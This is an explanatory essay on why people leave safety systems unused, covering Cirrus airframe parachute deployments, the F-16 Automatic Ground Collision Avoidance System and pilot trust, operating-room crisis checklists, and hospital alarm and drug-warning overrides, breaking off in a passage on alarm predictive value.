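When the pilot had caused the emergency, the odds of using the parachute were 2.9 times lower than after a mechanical failure or a collision with wildlife. Kirby suggests that these pilots may not recognise how much danger they are in. A stopped engine is hard to miss, but a disoriented pilot in cloud can believe the wings are level while the aircraft is turning and descending. Training pilots to pull the parachute handle does little good when they don't recognise the danger, which is one reason some fighter aircraft have systems that act without the pilot.

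The odds of a pilot using the parachute were about half as high with non-pilots aboard as when the pilot was alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Kirby's data included too few accidents to rule out a fairly large reduction in use.

### Deaths with and without the parachute

Among accidents where the aircraft was high enough to use the parachute, 2 of the 51 with a deployment were fatal, compared with 33 of the 52 without one. (Kirby's injury counts include one fewer deployment than the usage counts, which barely affects the comparison.) Six accidents with a deployment resulted in serious injuries, compared with one without, probably because some people who would have died were injured instead.

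If those death rates held in both periods, the rise in use would have lowered the share of fatal accidents considerably:

before 2013: 0.368 × 3.9% + 0.632 × 63.5% ≈ 42%

from 2013: 0.771 × 3.9% + 0.229 × 63.5% ≈ 18%

This probably overstates the benefit, because pilots who never pulled may already have been in worse trouble. Even so, the gap between 4% and 63% is too wide for that to explain all of it.

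Below 500 feet the pattern reversed. Five of nine deployments were fatal, compared with 46 of 178 accidents without one. But most accidents at that height are bad landings and similar mishaps, and nobody was hurt in 101 of the 178, whereas a pilot who pulls the handle at 300 feet is usually about to crash anyway. In Minnesota in June 2024, though, a pilot pulled the handle just above the ground after a failed landing, and all three people aboard survived, one with a minor injury.

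Alaziz, Stolfi and Olson (2017), in *Cirrus Airframe Parachute System and Odds of a Fatal Accident*, earlier compared 268 accidents at all heights. Eight of the 57 accidents with a deployment were fatal (14.0%), against 82 of the 211 without (38.9%). After adjustment for weather, phase of flight and other factors, the odds of a fatal accident were 13.1 times higher without a deployment, but the risk was only about three times higher. Six of the eight fatal deployments were too low and one was too fast. In the other, the aircraft had collided with another and caught fire.

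Better use of the parachute could not prevent every death. In Kirby's data, 51 of the 86 fatal accidents happened outside the parachute's height range. AVweb's *Cirrus Reports Dramatic Accident Reduction* (2014) gives Cirrus's more optimistic estimate that timely use might have prevented two out of three fatal accidents. Part of the difference may come from pilots who had enough height at first but lost it while hesitating.

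### Did the training cause the change?

The timing fits, since AVweb counted 31 deployments in the first 12 years and another 31 in roughly the next three. But there was no comparison group of Cirrus pilots who missed the campaign, and other things changed as well. Golf Hotel Whiskey had already reported a rise in deployments in about 2010, and Beach noted in 2015 that the Cirrus accident rate had been falling for a decade. The new course also covered flying technique and engine management. Millions of people also watched videos of successful deployments, including one filmed by the US Coast Guard near Hawaii in 2015.

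The accident files could also exaggerate the rise. Pulling the handle usually damages the aircraft, which puts the event in the files, while a glide to a runway without damage usually leaves no record. If the campaign had merely persuaded pilots to pull when they could have landed safely, the share of accidents with a deployment would have risen even though no one was saved. But this is probably not the whole explanation. In Kirby's counts, accidents in which the pilot was high enough to use the parachute but did not pull fell from 3.6 a year to 1.4, while the fleet grew. Better flying alone is unlikely to explain that fall, because accidents high enough for the parachute did not become rarer overall (5.7 a year before, 6.2 after).

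The campaign therefore probably deserves much of the credit, but the data can't show which part of it worked. Kirby attributes the rise to greater social acceptance of the parachute, which is plausible given how hostile some pilots had been. But Kirby counted deployments and did not measure attitudes, and simulator practice or the take-off rule could have produced the same rise.

Pilots may be more likely to use the parachute when they know the aircraft well. Alaziz and colleagues found that pilots who deployed it had a median of 350 hours in Cirrus aircraft, against 158 for those who did not, while total flying experience made no significant difference. However, the second group includes many landing accidents, where the parachute is useless and pilots new to Cirrus aircraft may be overrepresented.

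Some pilots do take more risks because they have a parachute. Most owners who answered Aviation Consumer's survey denied this, but Beach admitted to flying more direct routes over less hospitable ground. Any such effect was too small to stop Cirrus's fatal accident rate from falling. According to Aviation Consumer, it fell from 1.6 per 100,000 flight hours in 2012 to 0.78 for the three years to 2017. The average for US general aviation, which is mostly private flying, fell from 1.2 to between 0.80 and 0.98, so Cirrus went from worse than average to average or slightly better.

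### The record since 2018

Newer rates are hard to calculate because Cirrus does not publish its yearly flight hours. Durden (2025), in *Cirrus Safety*, counts six fatal accidents worldwide in 2024 among more than 10,000 SR-series aircraft, the propeller models discussed here. General aviation has kept improving too, and its US rate was 0.65 in 2023, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*.

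COPA's list contains 136 deployments or attempts from January 2013 to August 2026. COPA classes 120 of them as saves. Ten pulls came at too low an altitude and one at too high a speed, and four were what COPA calls anomalies, such as a rocket that failed to fire. The remaining case, a fatal accident near power lines in England, is still under investigation. By November 2026, COPA (2026) had counted 153 saves and 309 survivors since the first deployment.

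The list leaves out pilots who never pulled the parachute handle, and without a newer count like Kirby's, nobody knows whether uptake is still near 77%. Some parachutes still go unused. Bechtold reports in *Plane That Crashed, Killing Two At Lake Of The Ozarks* that two people died near the Missouri lake on 3 November 2026 in a small aircraft whose parachute never deployed. Investigators have not yet explained why.

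Cirrus also has to keep training pilots who are new to its aircraft. Its head of flight training told Aviation Consumer in 2019 that used-aircraft sales might bring in 500 to 1,000 of them a year, and some hire instructors who don't know the Cirrus. The company has offered these buyers free training since 2017, but it had no firm figures on how many took it.

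## Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

Many F-16 fighters carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), software that flies the aircraft away from the ground when the pilot has failed to. Like a fire sprinkler, it needs no action from the pilot in an emergency, as long as it is switched on and working.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. According to Weber, writing for the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, these crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

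### Why a warning is not enough

Fighter pilots already had ground warnings. But a hard turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's head to cause unconsciousness, leaving the pilot unable to respond to an alarm. A disoriented pilot may hear the alarm and still make the wrong correction, because pulling back on the stick while upside down brings the aircraft closer to the ground. A pilot absorbed in a target may not notice the alarm.

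Warnings have greatly reduced this kind of crash in aviation generally. But a 2005–06 Defense Department analysis found that the rate in fighter and attack aircraft had not changed despite numerous warning systems, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014). Some pilots had also switched off the warnings because they sounded needlessly.

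A warning can still rescue a pilot who has passed out if the aircraft is high enough. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025 and whose aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000. Another pilot called him repeatedly over the radio until he came round. He would probably have died if he had passed out at 3,000 feet.

### How the recovery works

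The computer uses the navigation system to locate the aircraft on a digital terrain map. It projects the flight path ahead, works out the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that recovery path with the ground. As long as the recovery would clear the ground by a set margin, the computer does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

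Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the recovery begins. The pilot can interrupt the recovery, and can also start one manually if he realises he is disoriented.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot in Arizona who passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright and began to climb. The student then woke up and pulled up harder.

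### Choosing the last moment

An early recovery leaves more margin for errors in the map or the aircraft's position. But fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose, so a system that acted early would keep interrupting them.

To find out what pilots would accept, engineers in the 1990s had them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety and whether they had pulled up too soon or too late. The engineers found that pilots consider a recovery a nuisance if it begins more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it would still work.

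An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 500 feet in 1.5 seconds. A recovery that began at the limit would therefore clear flat ground by about 500 feet if the map, position and predicted path were all exact. Because they never are, the 1.5 seconds have to cover the errors in all three. Better maps and sensors make those errors smaller, so the system can act later without becoming more dangerous.

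The 1.5-second limit also explains why better warnings would not have solved the problem. Earlier research had shown that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably. A warning therefore has to sound at least two seconds before the last moment for recovery, which a pilot who is watching the ground finds premature. Niedober and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a ground warning that is both useful and free of nuisance. An automatic recovery needs no reaction time, so it can begin within the 1.5 seconds.

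### Why preventing collisions came third

The engineers required the system, in order of priority, to do no harm, not impede the mission and prevent collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives examples of each. To do no harm, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a part it depends on has failed. To avoid impeding the mission, it must not interfere with landings, and the pilot must be able to switch it off. For low flying, the pilot can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives less protection.

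Ranking crash prevention last among the system's priorities makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. Suppose it would prevent 98% of ground crashes when on, but pilots leave it on for only 70% of their flights. If all flights are equally dangerous, it prevents about 69% of crashes (0.98 × 0.70). Making it perfect would add just over one percentage point, while persuading pilots to leave it on all the time would add 29. Widening the safety margin to catch the last few crashes could easily lead to more deaths than it prevents, because pilots might turn the system off more often.

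*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that being able to switch the system off helped pilots trust it. Removing the off switch might therefore have made them resist its installation more strongly.

### Thirty years of development

Work on the system began in 1984, but the Air Force did not start fitting it to its F-16s until September 2014. Some of the delay was technical. The first version relied on a radar altimeter, and engineers added the digital map in the early 1990s. In 1998, with Swedish help, they completed a version that worked across the F-16's full range of flight conditions.

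The rest of the delay had more to do with money and attitudes. Koltai, Ho and colleagues found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that combat equipment was often funded ahead of safety equipment. Some people in the Air Force believed that ground crashes "weed out the weak". In 2003 the US defense secretary ordered the armed services to halve their accidents, and the analysis that followed found that fighters could meet this target only with Auto GCAS. Engineers carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in tests in 2010, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

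Lockheed Martin says more than 600 US F-16s have the system, and the F-35 has had it since 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two types of carrier aircraft. In December 2026, Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Lockheed Martin would supply it for Israeli F-16s.

### Saves, and crashes the system did not prevent

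Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. These totals are probably out of date, since many more aircraft now carry the system.

Counting an incident as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is well founded when the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two such F-16 cases over Nevada in 2020, in one of which the system took over at about 2,600 feet. A conscious pilot might have pulled up at the last second, but this is less likely because the system acts only after an alert pilot would normally have pulled up.

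The often-quoted 98% figure is an estimate of the share of past ground crashes the system could have prevented, not a measured success rate. Measuring the success rate would require knowing how often aircraft hit the ground with the system switched on, and a list of saves leaves out those crashes.

Many of the documented deaths involved aircraft without the system. In 2001 a crash killed the photographer Judson Brohmer and Major Aaron George, a pilot in the squadron that later tested the system. A later commander of the squadron, quoted by Air Force Reserve Command, said an automatic recovery could have saved them. Two more F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in November and December 2014, just after the Air Force had begun fitting the system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

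Other crashes have causes the system was not designed to handle. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that an F-16 crashed in Michigan in September 2026 after a possible bird strike. The system works by pulling the aircraft up, which does not help much if the engine has stopped.

### How pilots came to trust it

Pilots put up "fierce resistance" to the system, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides by military researchers. Joseph Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues studied how their resistance changed.

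In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots, the people who knew the system best. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it did not go off needlessly. They also valued its reliability, the arrowheads and the fact that it used the same recovery they had been trained to fly themselves.

Test pilots who had helped develop the system were likely to think well of it, so the team then turned to ordinary squadrons. Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018:

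| Year of study | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | varied, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and had seen many early errors. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flying. The video from the Arizona student's head-up display, which circulated among the squadrons, did much to change this, and Lyons calls it the tipping point. Pilots also began practising the recovery by starting it manually, so they knew what an automatic one would feel like. Their trust kept rising even though they had begun to complain about a new kind of nuisance activation, which engineers were preparing to fix.

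The rise in trust is large and fits the reasons pilots gave, but the samples shrank each year, and Lyons's figures don't measure the share of flights with the system switched on. Saves, training and familiarity increased together, so the study can't separate their effects.

The activation figures also suggest that most activations were not saves. In the smallest sample alone, 34% of 77 pilots, or about 26, had experienced an activation. That is more than twice the number of F-16s that Lockheed Martin counts as saved in the whole fleet. Some of the other activations were presumably nuisances, and in some the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway. Pilots evidently tolerated these activations, perhaps because each lasted only seconds and most pilots had never had one.

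Pride was less of an obstacle for these pilots than for Cirrus pilots reluctant to pull the parachute. In the first-year interviews, pilots said that an activation did not harm their reputation. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analyses these interviews in more detail. Pilots could also accept the system without admitting that they might need it themselves. Many of the test pilots Koltai and colleagues interviewed thought it would be good for their colleagues but did not mention their own safety. A pilot who thinks this way might never pull a parachute handle, but an automatic system will still protect him if he leaves it on.

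### Flying lower, losing control and failed computers

Pilots might come to depend on the system and take more risks. Three of the 15 test pilots in Koltai and colleagues' study said it would change how pilots fly, and one admitted to feeling more comfortable flying lower with it. The arrowheads are a particular worry because pilots could use them to gauge how close to the ground they can get. Test pilots disagreed about whether the arrowheads should be on by default. By the third year of Lyons's study, pilots were using them in training for strafing, or diving to fire at targets on the ground. This may only teach pilots when to pull up, but the engineers had wanted the system to leave flying habits unchanged. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment comparing how low pilots fly with and without the arrowheads, which would be a better test than asking pilots.

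Fighter pilots also dislike losing control of the aircraft. But 64% of the test pilots said they would be comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The pilots with the least experience of the system were the most cautious. Pilots also give up fairly little control, because the system acts for a few seconds, at a point when an alert pilot would already have acted.

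The most serious technical objection to Auto GCAS is that its maps and sensors can fail. With a faulty navigation unit, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the parts it depends on and stays inactive if one has failed. This puts "do no harm" first, but it leaves the pilot unprotected when other things may also be going wrong.

On 6 January 2026 an F-16 disappeared off Taiwan on a night mission after its pilot, Captain Hsin Po-yi, reported a computer fault that kept him from seeing his flight path or altitude. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s still lacked Auto GCAS because their analogue flight controls make it hard to install. The crash led to calls to speed up the work. But a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS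 could not have worked on this flight because it takes its data from the computer that had failed.

### When automatic activation suits a hazard

Auto GCAS handles one hazard that a computer can define precisely. The terrain is fixed and mapped, no pilot wants to hit it, and one manoeuvre avoids it in nearly every case, whereas the related system for avoiding other aircraft has to evaluate nine. An avalanche is harder for a sensor to recognise, and a model that reviews an AI agent's commands has no equivalent of a terrain map to check them against.

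An automatic recovery is also easy to reverse. The pilot loses a few seconds and perhaps an attack run if the recovery was needless, whereas a needless parachute deployment usually wrecks the aircraft. Some units switched the system off in situations where an unexpected 5g pull could do serious damage, such as close formation.

Finally, false activations have to be rare enough that people leave the system on. To achieve this, the engineers first measured what pilots would tolerate and then decided when the system should act. It can act so late because the recovery takes no reaction time and the flight path over the next few seconds is predictable. If the hazard were harder to predict, the system would have to either act earlier and produce more false activations or act late and miss more real emergencies.

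## Emergency checklists in the operating room

A surgical team in a crisis usually has more time than a fighter pilot about to hit the ground, but no computer can respond for them. Several people have to complete a dozen or more steps, some of which they may not have performed for years, so many hospitals keep crisis checklists in the operating room. These are a type of cognitive aid, which is a checklist, card or manual that guides people through a task while they do it. In most simulations, teams miss far fewer steps with a crisis checklist, but clinicians seldom take one out in real emergencies.

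### What a crisis checklist contains

The Stanford Anesthesia Cognitive Aid Program's *Emergency Manual* (2022) covers 26 emergencies, from cardiac arrest to a power failure. One is malignant hyperthermia, an inherited reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs in which the muscles go rigid and the body overheats. An anaesthetist can work for many years without seeing a case.

The entry for malignant hyperthermia starts with the signs, such as a fast heart rate and rising carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, and lists other conditions that look similar. The team should call for help and for the cart with the antidote, dantrolene, then stop the drugs that trigger the reaction and give pure oxygen. The first dose of dantrolene is 2.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 175 milligrams for a 70-kilogram patient. The older form of the drug comes in 20-milligram vials, so the team needs nine of them, each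 mixed with 60 millilitres of water. The entry includes this calculation and advice to assign several people to the mixing. The team repeats the dose every five minutes until the patient improves. Some patients need more than 10 milligrams per kilogram, which is more than 35 vials for a 70-kilogram patient.

Few people could recall all this in an emergency, but they rarely need the whole entry at once. An anaesthetist who has already stopped the gas may want only the dose, or the list of possible causes if the diagnosis is in doubt. Clebone, Klock and colleagues (2025), in *Why are critical event checklists not always used in the perioperative setting?*, call this selective use "sampling" and contrast it with aviation, where pilots go through a checklist in order. A fixed sequence suits two pilots because they have the same training and fly nearly identical aircraft, whereas an operating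 room holds several professions doing different jobs, and every patient is different.

### Fewer missed steps in simulations

The best-known evidence that crisis checklists work is a 2013 trial by Arriaga and colleagues, in which 17 operating-room teams from three hospitals worked through 106 simulated crises. The teams consisted of anaesthesia staff, nurses and surgical technologists, with a stand-in playing the surgeon (Medical Xpress, 2013). The crises included malignant hyperthermia, a severe allergic reaction, an air bubble in the bloodstream, and heavy bleeding followed by cardiac arrest (NEJM Clinician). Each team handled a randomly chosen half of its crises with checklists and the other half from memory.

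Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% when they worked from memory. Every team did better with the checklists. Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result.

Staff also made fewer errors with an aid in other simulations. *Do cognitive aids reduce error rates in resuscitation team performance?*, an Australian trial of an emergency-room handbook, found 54% fewer errors with the handbook. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites a simulation of a surgical ward in which staff omitted 10% of critical steps with an aid and 33% without one.

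*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* reports a randomised trial that found no significant benefit from checklists in emergencies staged in primary-care workplaces instead of a simulation centre. Staff used an adrenaline auto-injector incorrectly 76% of the time, and many teams struggled to ventilate the patient with a bag and mask. A checklist can't give people the skill to do what it reminds them to do. According to the paper, the successful trials used volunteers in simulators, who may behave differently in their own workplace. It is harder to establish whether crisis checklists save lives, because real crises are too rare and sudden for a trial of this kind.

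### How often clinicians use them in real emergencies

The researchers in these trials made sure teams had the checklists to hand, but Clebone and colleagues studied ordinary practice. They surveyed the anaesthesia department at the University of Chicago in the summer of 2016 and again in 2017, asking clinicians about critical events in the previous three to six months. Between the surveys, the department put laminated cards in the top drawer of every anaesthesia machine and marked each drawer with a red-bordered sticker. It also gave lectures on why and how to use the cards, and posted enlarged copies in a common area.

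Clinicians used a cognitive aid in 12 of 180 critical events (7%) before the programme and in 15 of 155 (10%) after it. The difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from a fall of 3 percentage points to a rise of 9).

These rates are low partly because the survey counted events involving low blood pressure, low oxygen or an unexpectedly difficult airway, and the new set had no card for any of them. Those three problems account for about 40% of the reasons people gave for not using an aid. But excluding those events would raise the combined rate only from 8% to about 13%, even if every recorded use came from another kind of event.

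Clebone and colleagues sorted the reasons into six groups:

| Reason for not using an aid | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Not available (did not have it or forgot about it) | 50 | 17 |
| Not needed (knew what to do, or thought it would not help) | 60 | 57 |
| Another person was running the crisis | 25 | 13 |
| No time | 14 | 19 |
| Used in another way (for example, from memory) | 15 | 16 |
| No reason given | 21 | 27 |
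| Total | 185 | 149 |

The programme did make the cards easier to find and remember, since reports of "not available" fell by two-thirds, but clinicians reported only three more uses. Improving one step exposed a weakness in the next. A clinician without a card never has to decide whether to use it, but once the card is in the drawer, they may decide it isn't needed. Reports of "not needed" hardly changed, and because the total number of reasons fell, their share rose from 32% to 38%.

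"No time" did not fall either. It rose from 14 to 19, an increase small enough to be chance, and lectures and a sticker were unlikely to give anyone more time. "Another person was running the crisis" fell by about half, possibly because more people now thought they could use the cards themselves.

### Whether "not needed" is sound judgement

Some of these clinicians probably didn't need the checklist. Low blood pressure, low oxygen and a slow heart rate account for 48 of the 117 "not needed" answers, and anaesthetists routinely deal with milder versions of these problems. Trainees can also do well from memory in a rare emergency. In *Evaluation of anesthesiology residents in the diagnosis and control of malignant hyperthermia*, none of 15 pairs of trainees forgot an essential step in a simulated case, with or without an aid, but the pairs with a poster or an app scored higher overall.

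But clinicians can't easily tell whether they need the card, because people don't notice a step they have forgotten. The teams in Arriaga's study missed nearly a quarter of the steps when they worked from memory, and many of them presumably felt they knew what to do. Knowledge also fades quickly. *Impact of Critical Event Checklists on Anaesthetist Performance* (Siddiqui, Ng and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people who had passed a life-support course failed when retested as little as four months later.

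Most likely, clinicians usually know how to start but overestimate how much of the rest they will remember. Starting from memory is sensible when every second counts, and the team can still use the card a minute later to check what they have missed. In 30% of the events where clinicians in Chicago used an aid, they said they had turned to it after taking the first critical steps.

Pride also plays a part, as it did among Cirrus pilots. *Factors associated with the use of cognitive aids in operating room crises* (Alidina, Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues, 2018) includes interviews with 37 people about introducing the checklists where they worked. Six had met colleagues who thought that consulting one in a crisis would show weakness or make them look incompetent. Seven had met colleagues who considered the checklists unnecessary because they had everything memorised. Yet 90% of the people in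 the main survey said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient. Some clinicians may therefore resist the checklists because they think only other people need them, not because they doubt that the checklists work.

### Hospitals that downloaded the checklists

A hospital can adopt a checklist without its staff ever using it. Alidina and colleagues contacted everyone who had downloaded crisis checklists from Stanford or Ariadne Labs, a research centre in Boston, between January 2013 and January 2016. Of the 1,700 people who gave usable answers, 709 (42%) said their operating rooms were not using the checklists, and another 225 were still introducing them. The true share not using them is probably higher, because only 14% of the people contacted replied, and those who had made no progress with the checklists had less reason to answer.

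The researchers then looked more closely at 368 respondents from US hospitals and surgical centres that had introduced the checklists. About 65% agreed that staff used them regularly in relevant emergencies. That excludes people who neither agreed nor disagreed. Counting them as "no" would lower the figure, possibly to as little as 39%, depending on how many worked in the United States.

Regular use was more common where the facility had done more to introduce the checklists. The survey asked about eight steps:

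- presenting the checklist at meetings
- forming a team from several professions to review it
- adapting it to the facility
- trying it out
- training staff
- repeating the training
- monitoring use
- extending it beyond the operating room

Among respondents whose facilities had taken none of these eight steps, 26% reported regular use, compared with 37% for one step, 61% for two, 84% for four and 92% for all eight. After adjustment for other factors, each additional step was associated with 57% higher odds of regular use. Leadership support and dedicated training time were each associated with more than three times the odds.

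These percentages do not show that the steps increased use. A hospital may extend a checklist to other departments because staff already like and use it. Each respondent also reported both the steps and the use, and decided what "regularly" meant.

The Chicago department had set up a task force, written its own cards, presented them and trained its staff, roughly four of the eight steps. In Alidina and colleagues' survey, 84% of respondents at hospitals that had taken four steps reported regular use, but clinicians in Chicago used an aid in only about one event in ten. The hospitals may differ, but people who introduce a checklist probably also overestimate how often their colleagues use it. Counting the emergencies in which clinicians used an aid is a better measure, although the Chicago count still relied on memory.

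### A person to fetch the checklist and read it aloud

Stanford's programme recommends that one person, the reader, read the steps aloud, check doses and make sure the team has done the vital things, while the leader watches the patient and directs everyone else. This helps with several obstacles in the Chicago survey, because a leader with no time to read can still listen, and a clinician who isn't in charge has a reason to pick up the card.

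A reader can also help when the leader has forgotten the checklist exists. The programme suggests training everyone to ask, "Would you like me to get/read the emergency manual?" In its experience, leaders often say yes and admit that stress made them forget it. Similarly, the flight instructor reminded a pilot over Tennessee about her parachute.

The evidence for using a dedicated reader comes from simulations. Burden and colleagues staged 31 cases of malignant hyperthermia or cardiac arrest in pregnancy in a 2012 pilot study, which the Stanford manual cites. A medical student acted as reader and prompted the trainee doctor to use the aid if the doctor was failing to manage the crisis. Huang, Sanchez and colleagues write in *Best Location and Reader Role in Usage of Emergency Manuals* (2019) that a dedicated reader significantly increases the share of vital actions that teams complete in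 simulations.

It is less clear who the reader should be. In Huang and colleagues' survey of 114 anaesthetists in China who had experience with the manuals, 58% preferred the senior physician and only 7% an operating-room nurse. The researchers explain that the senior physician in China is generally held responsible for what happens to the patient, so it seems natural for the same person to read and lead. But the main advantage of a separate reader is that the leader can keep watching the patient. The survey recorded only opinions, so a junior reader seems the better choice until someone compares the results of the two.

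### Placement, lectures and drills

In the same survey, 92% of respondents had used the manual at the anaesthesia station inside the operating room, and hardly anyone had fetched it from elsewhere. Keeping it within reach is clearly sensible, but the Chicago programme, which had done that, and a randomised experiment both suggest that it isn't enough.

Siddiqui and colleagues ran 78 simulated emergencies with 25 senior anaesthesia trainees at a children's hospital in Toronto. Half the trainees learned about a set of checklists from a lecture and half from an online module. A binder of the checklists, which also exist as a phone app, was in plain view in about half the simulations. Trainees used a checklist in only 18% of the simulations. The rate was 20% with the binder in view and 16% without it, and also 20% after the lecture and 16% after the online module. The experiment was too small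 to rule out a moderate effect of the binder or the teaching method, but neither came close to making checklist use routine.

Drills look more promising, because they let people practise taking the checklist out. *Simulation Competition Enhances Emergency Manual Uses During Actual Critical Events* (Huang, Parus and colleagues, 2018) reports surveys of anaesthetists at two hospitals in Zhongshan, China, before and a year after a contest called Simulation Wars. Teams wrote and filmed a simulated emergency, following the Stanford manual, then performed live. The share of anaesthetists who said they had used the manual in a real emergency during the past year rose from 67% (30 of 45) to 85% (41 of 48).

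This much higher figure can't be compared directly with Chicago's 10%, because the Zhongshan survey measured whether each person had used the manual at least once in a year. An anaesthetist who faced eight critical events a year, with a 10% chance of using the manual in each, would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of using it at least once. Most anaesthetists could therefore truthfully say they had used the manual even if they left it closed in nearly every emergency. The rise after the contest is still encouraging, but most of it came from one of the two hospitals, and there was no comparison group.

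Giving away manuals may help too, though the evidence is weaker. *Free Emergency Manual Books Improve Actual Clinical Use During Crisis in China* (Huang, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 818 anaesthetists after a campaign that distributed 40,000 copies. Among those who had applied for and received a free manual, 70% had used one in a crisis, compared with 34% of the rest. Hospitals had to apply for the books, so the recipients were probably already keener to use them. They had also done more group study and simulation training.

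When asked why they had not used a manual in a crisis, 74% of all respondents cited a lack of training and 35% said doctors must remember the protocols. In a separate question about obstacles, 56% said events in the operating room happen too quickly. Training could help with this too, because people who have practised can find the right page faster. Cirrus pilots practise this way in a simulator, but 67% of the Chinese anaesthetists said nobody had organised simulation training for them.

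### Checklists designed for quick lookup

To use a checklist, a clinician has to know which page to open. In the Toronto experiment, trainees used a checklist in 45% of the emergencies that had a specific diagnosis, such as malignant hyperthermia, but in only 2% of those that called for a general checklist for a problem such as low oxygen. The general checklists are meant to help people work out what is wrong, so trainees rarely used them when the diagnosis was least certain. BestBETs, a collection of short evidence reviews, summarises an older simulation that fits this pattern. In it, 79% of trainees facing malignant hyperthermia chose to use an aid, and those who consulted it more often got higher scores.

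Teams that open a checklist too early may pick the wrong one, which could be worse than using none. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a simulation in which 25% of teams chose the wrong aid. Their own trainees always chose correctly, perhaps because they waited until they were confident of the diagnosis. A better general checklist would therefore have to be useful before the team has settled on a cause, for instance by listing the most dangerous possibilities first.

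An aid used for lookup should give the answer with no further work. At one centre, the aid for local-anaesthetic poisoning left staff to calculate the antidote dose. In simulations, some staff miscalculated it by a factor of 10 to 20, and others ignored the aid and guessed. The centre rewrote the aid to remove the calculation. The new version seemed useful in calm conditions but did not appear to help in a simulated crisis, so designers need to test aids on people under pressure.

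A well-designed aid may even save time. *Emergency Airway Management*, a review of research on airway emergencies, cites a study in which anaesthetists with a visual aid decided to cut an opening in the patient's neck 8.5 seconds sooner on average. Lack of time is therefore a weak reason not to use an aid, at least one that people can take in at a glance.

### Screens, headsets and apps

Clebone and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing the checklist on a large screen so that everyone in the room can see it. This could help people who don't use the checklist because someone else is in charge.

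*Augmented Reality in Enhancing Operating Room Crisis Checklist Adherence* (Ebnali Harari, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested a headset that displays the checklist in the wearer's field of view. The 24 teams missed 15% of critical steps with the headset, 18% with a paper checklist and 30% with neither. Most of the benefit came from having a checklist, and the headset's additional gain over paper was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). Heart-rate measurements suggested that the headset increased the anaesthetists' mental load.

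The trial assigned the headset to teams, so it can't show whether clinicians would choose to wear one. *Evaluation of a Cognitive Aid Application to Improve Non-Technical Skills* (Hölzing, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation, because it randomly assigned 62 pairs of doctors and nurses to run a simulated resuscitation with or without an app, then assessed how the team leader performed. A headset also has to be charged and within reach when the crisis begins, while a laminated card in a drawer needs no maintenance. To find out whether either device would do better than the cards in Chicago, researchers would have to leave it in working operating rooms and count how often clinicians pick it up.

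## Hospital alarms and drug warnings that staff override

A heart monitor sounds an alarm when the patient's heart rate leaves the set limits, so staff don't have to remember it the way an anaesthetist has to remember a crisis checklist. Prescribing software likewise warns doctors when they order two drugs that interact. Staff still leave many alarms unanswered and click past most drug warnings, often with good reason, since most of these signals are false or call for no action.

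### Why most alarms for a rare danger are false

How far staff can believe an alarm depends on three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous events that set it off, and specificity is the share of safe intervals in which it stays silent. Prevalence is the share of intervals that contain an event. Together they give the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true:

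true alarms = prevalence × sensitivity

false alarms = (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

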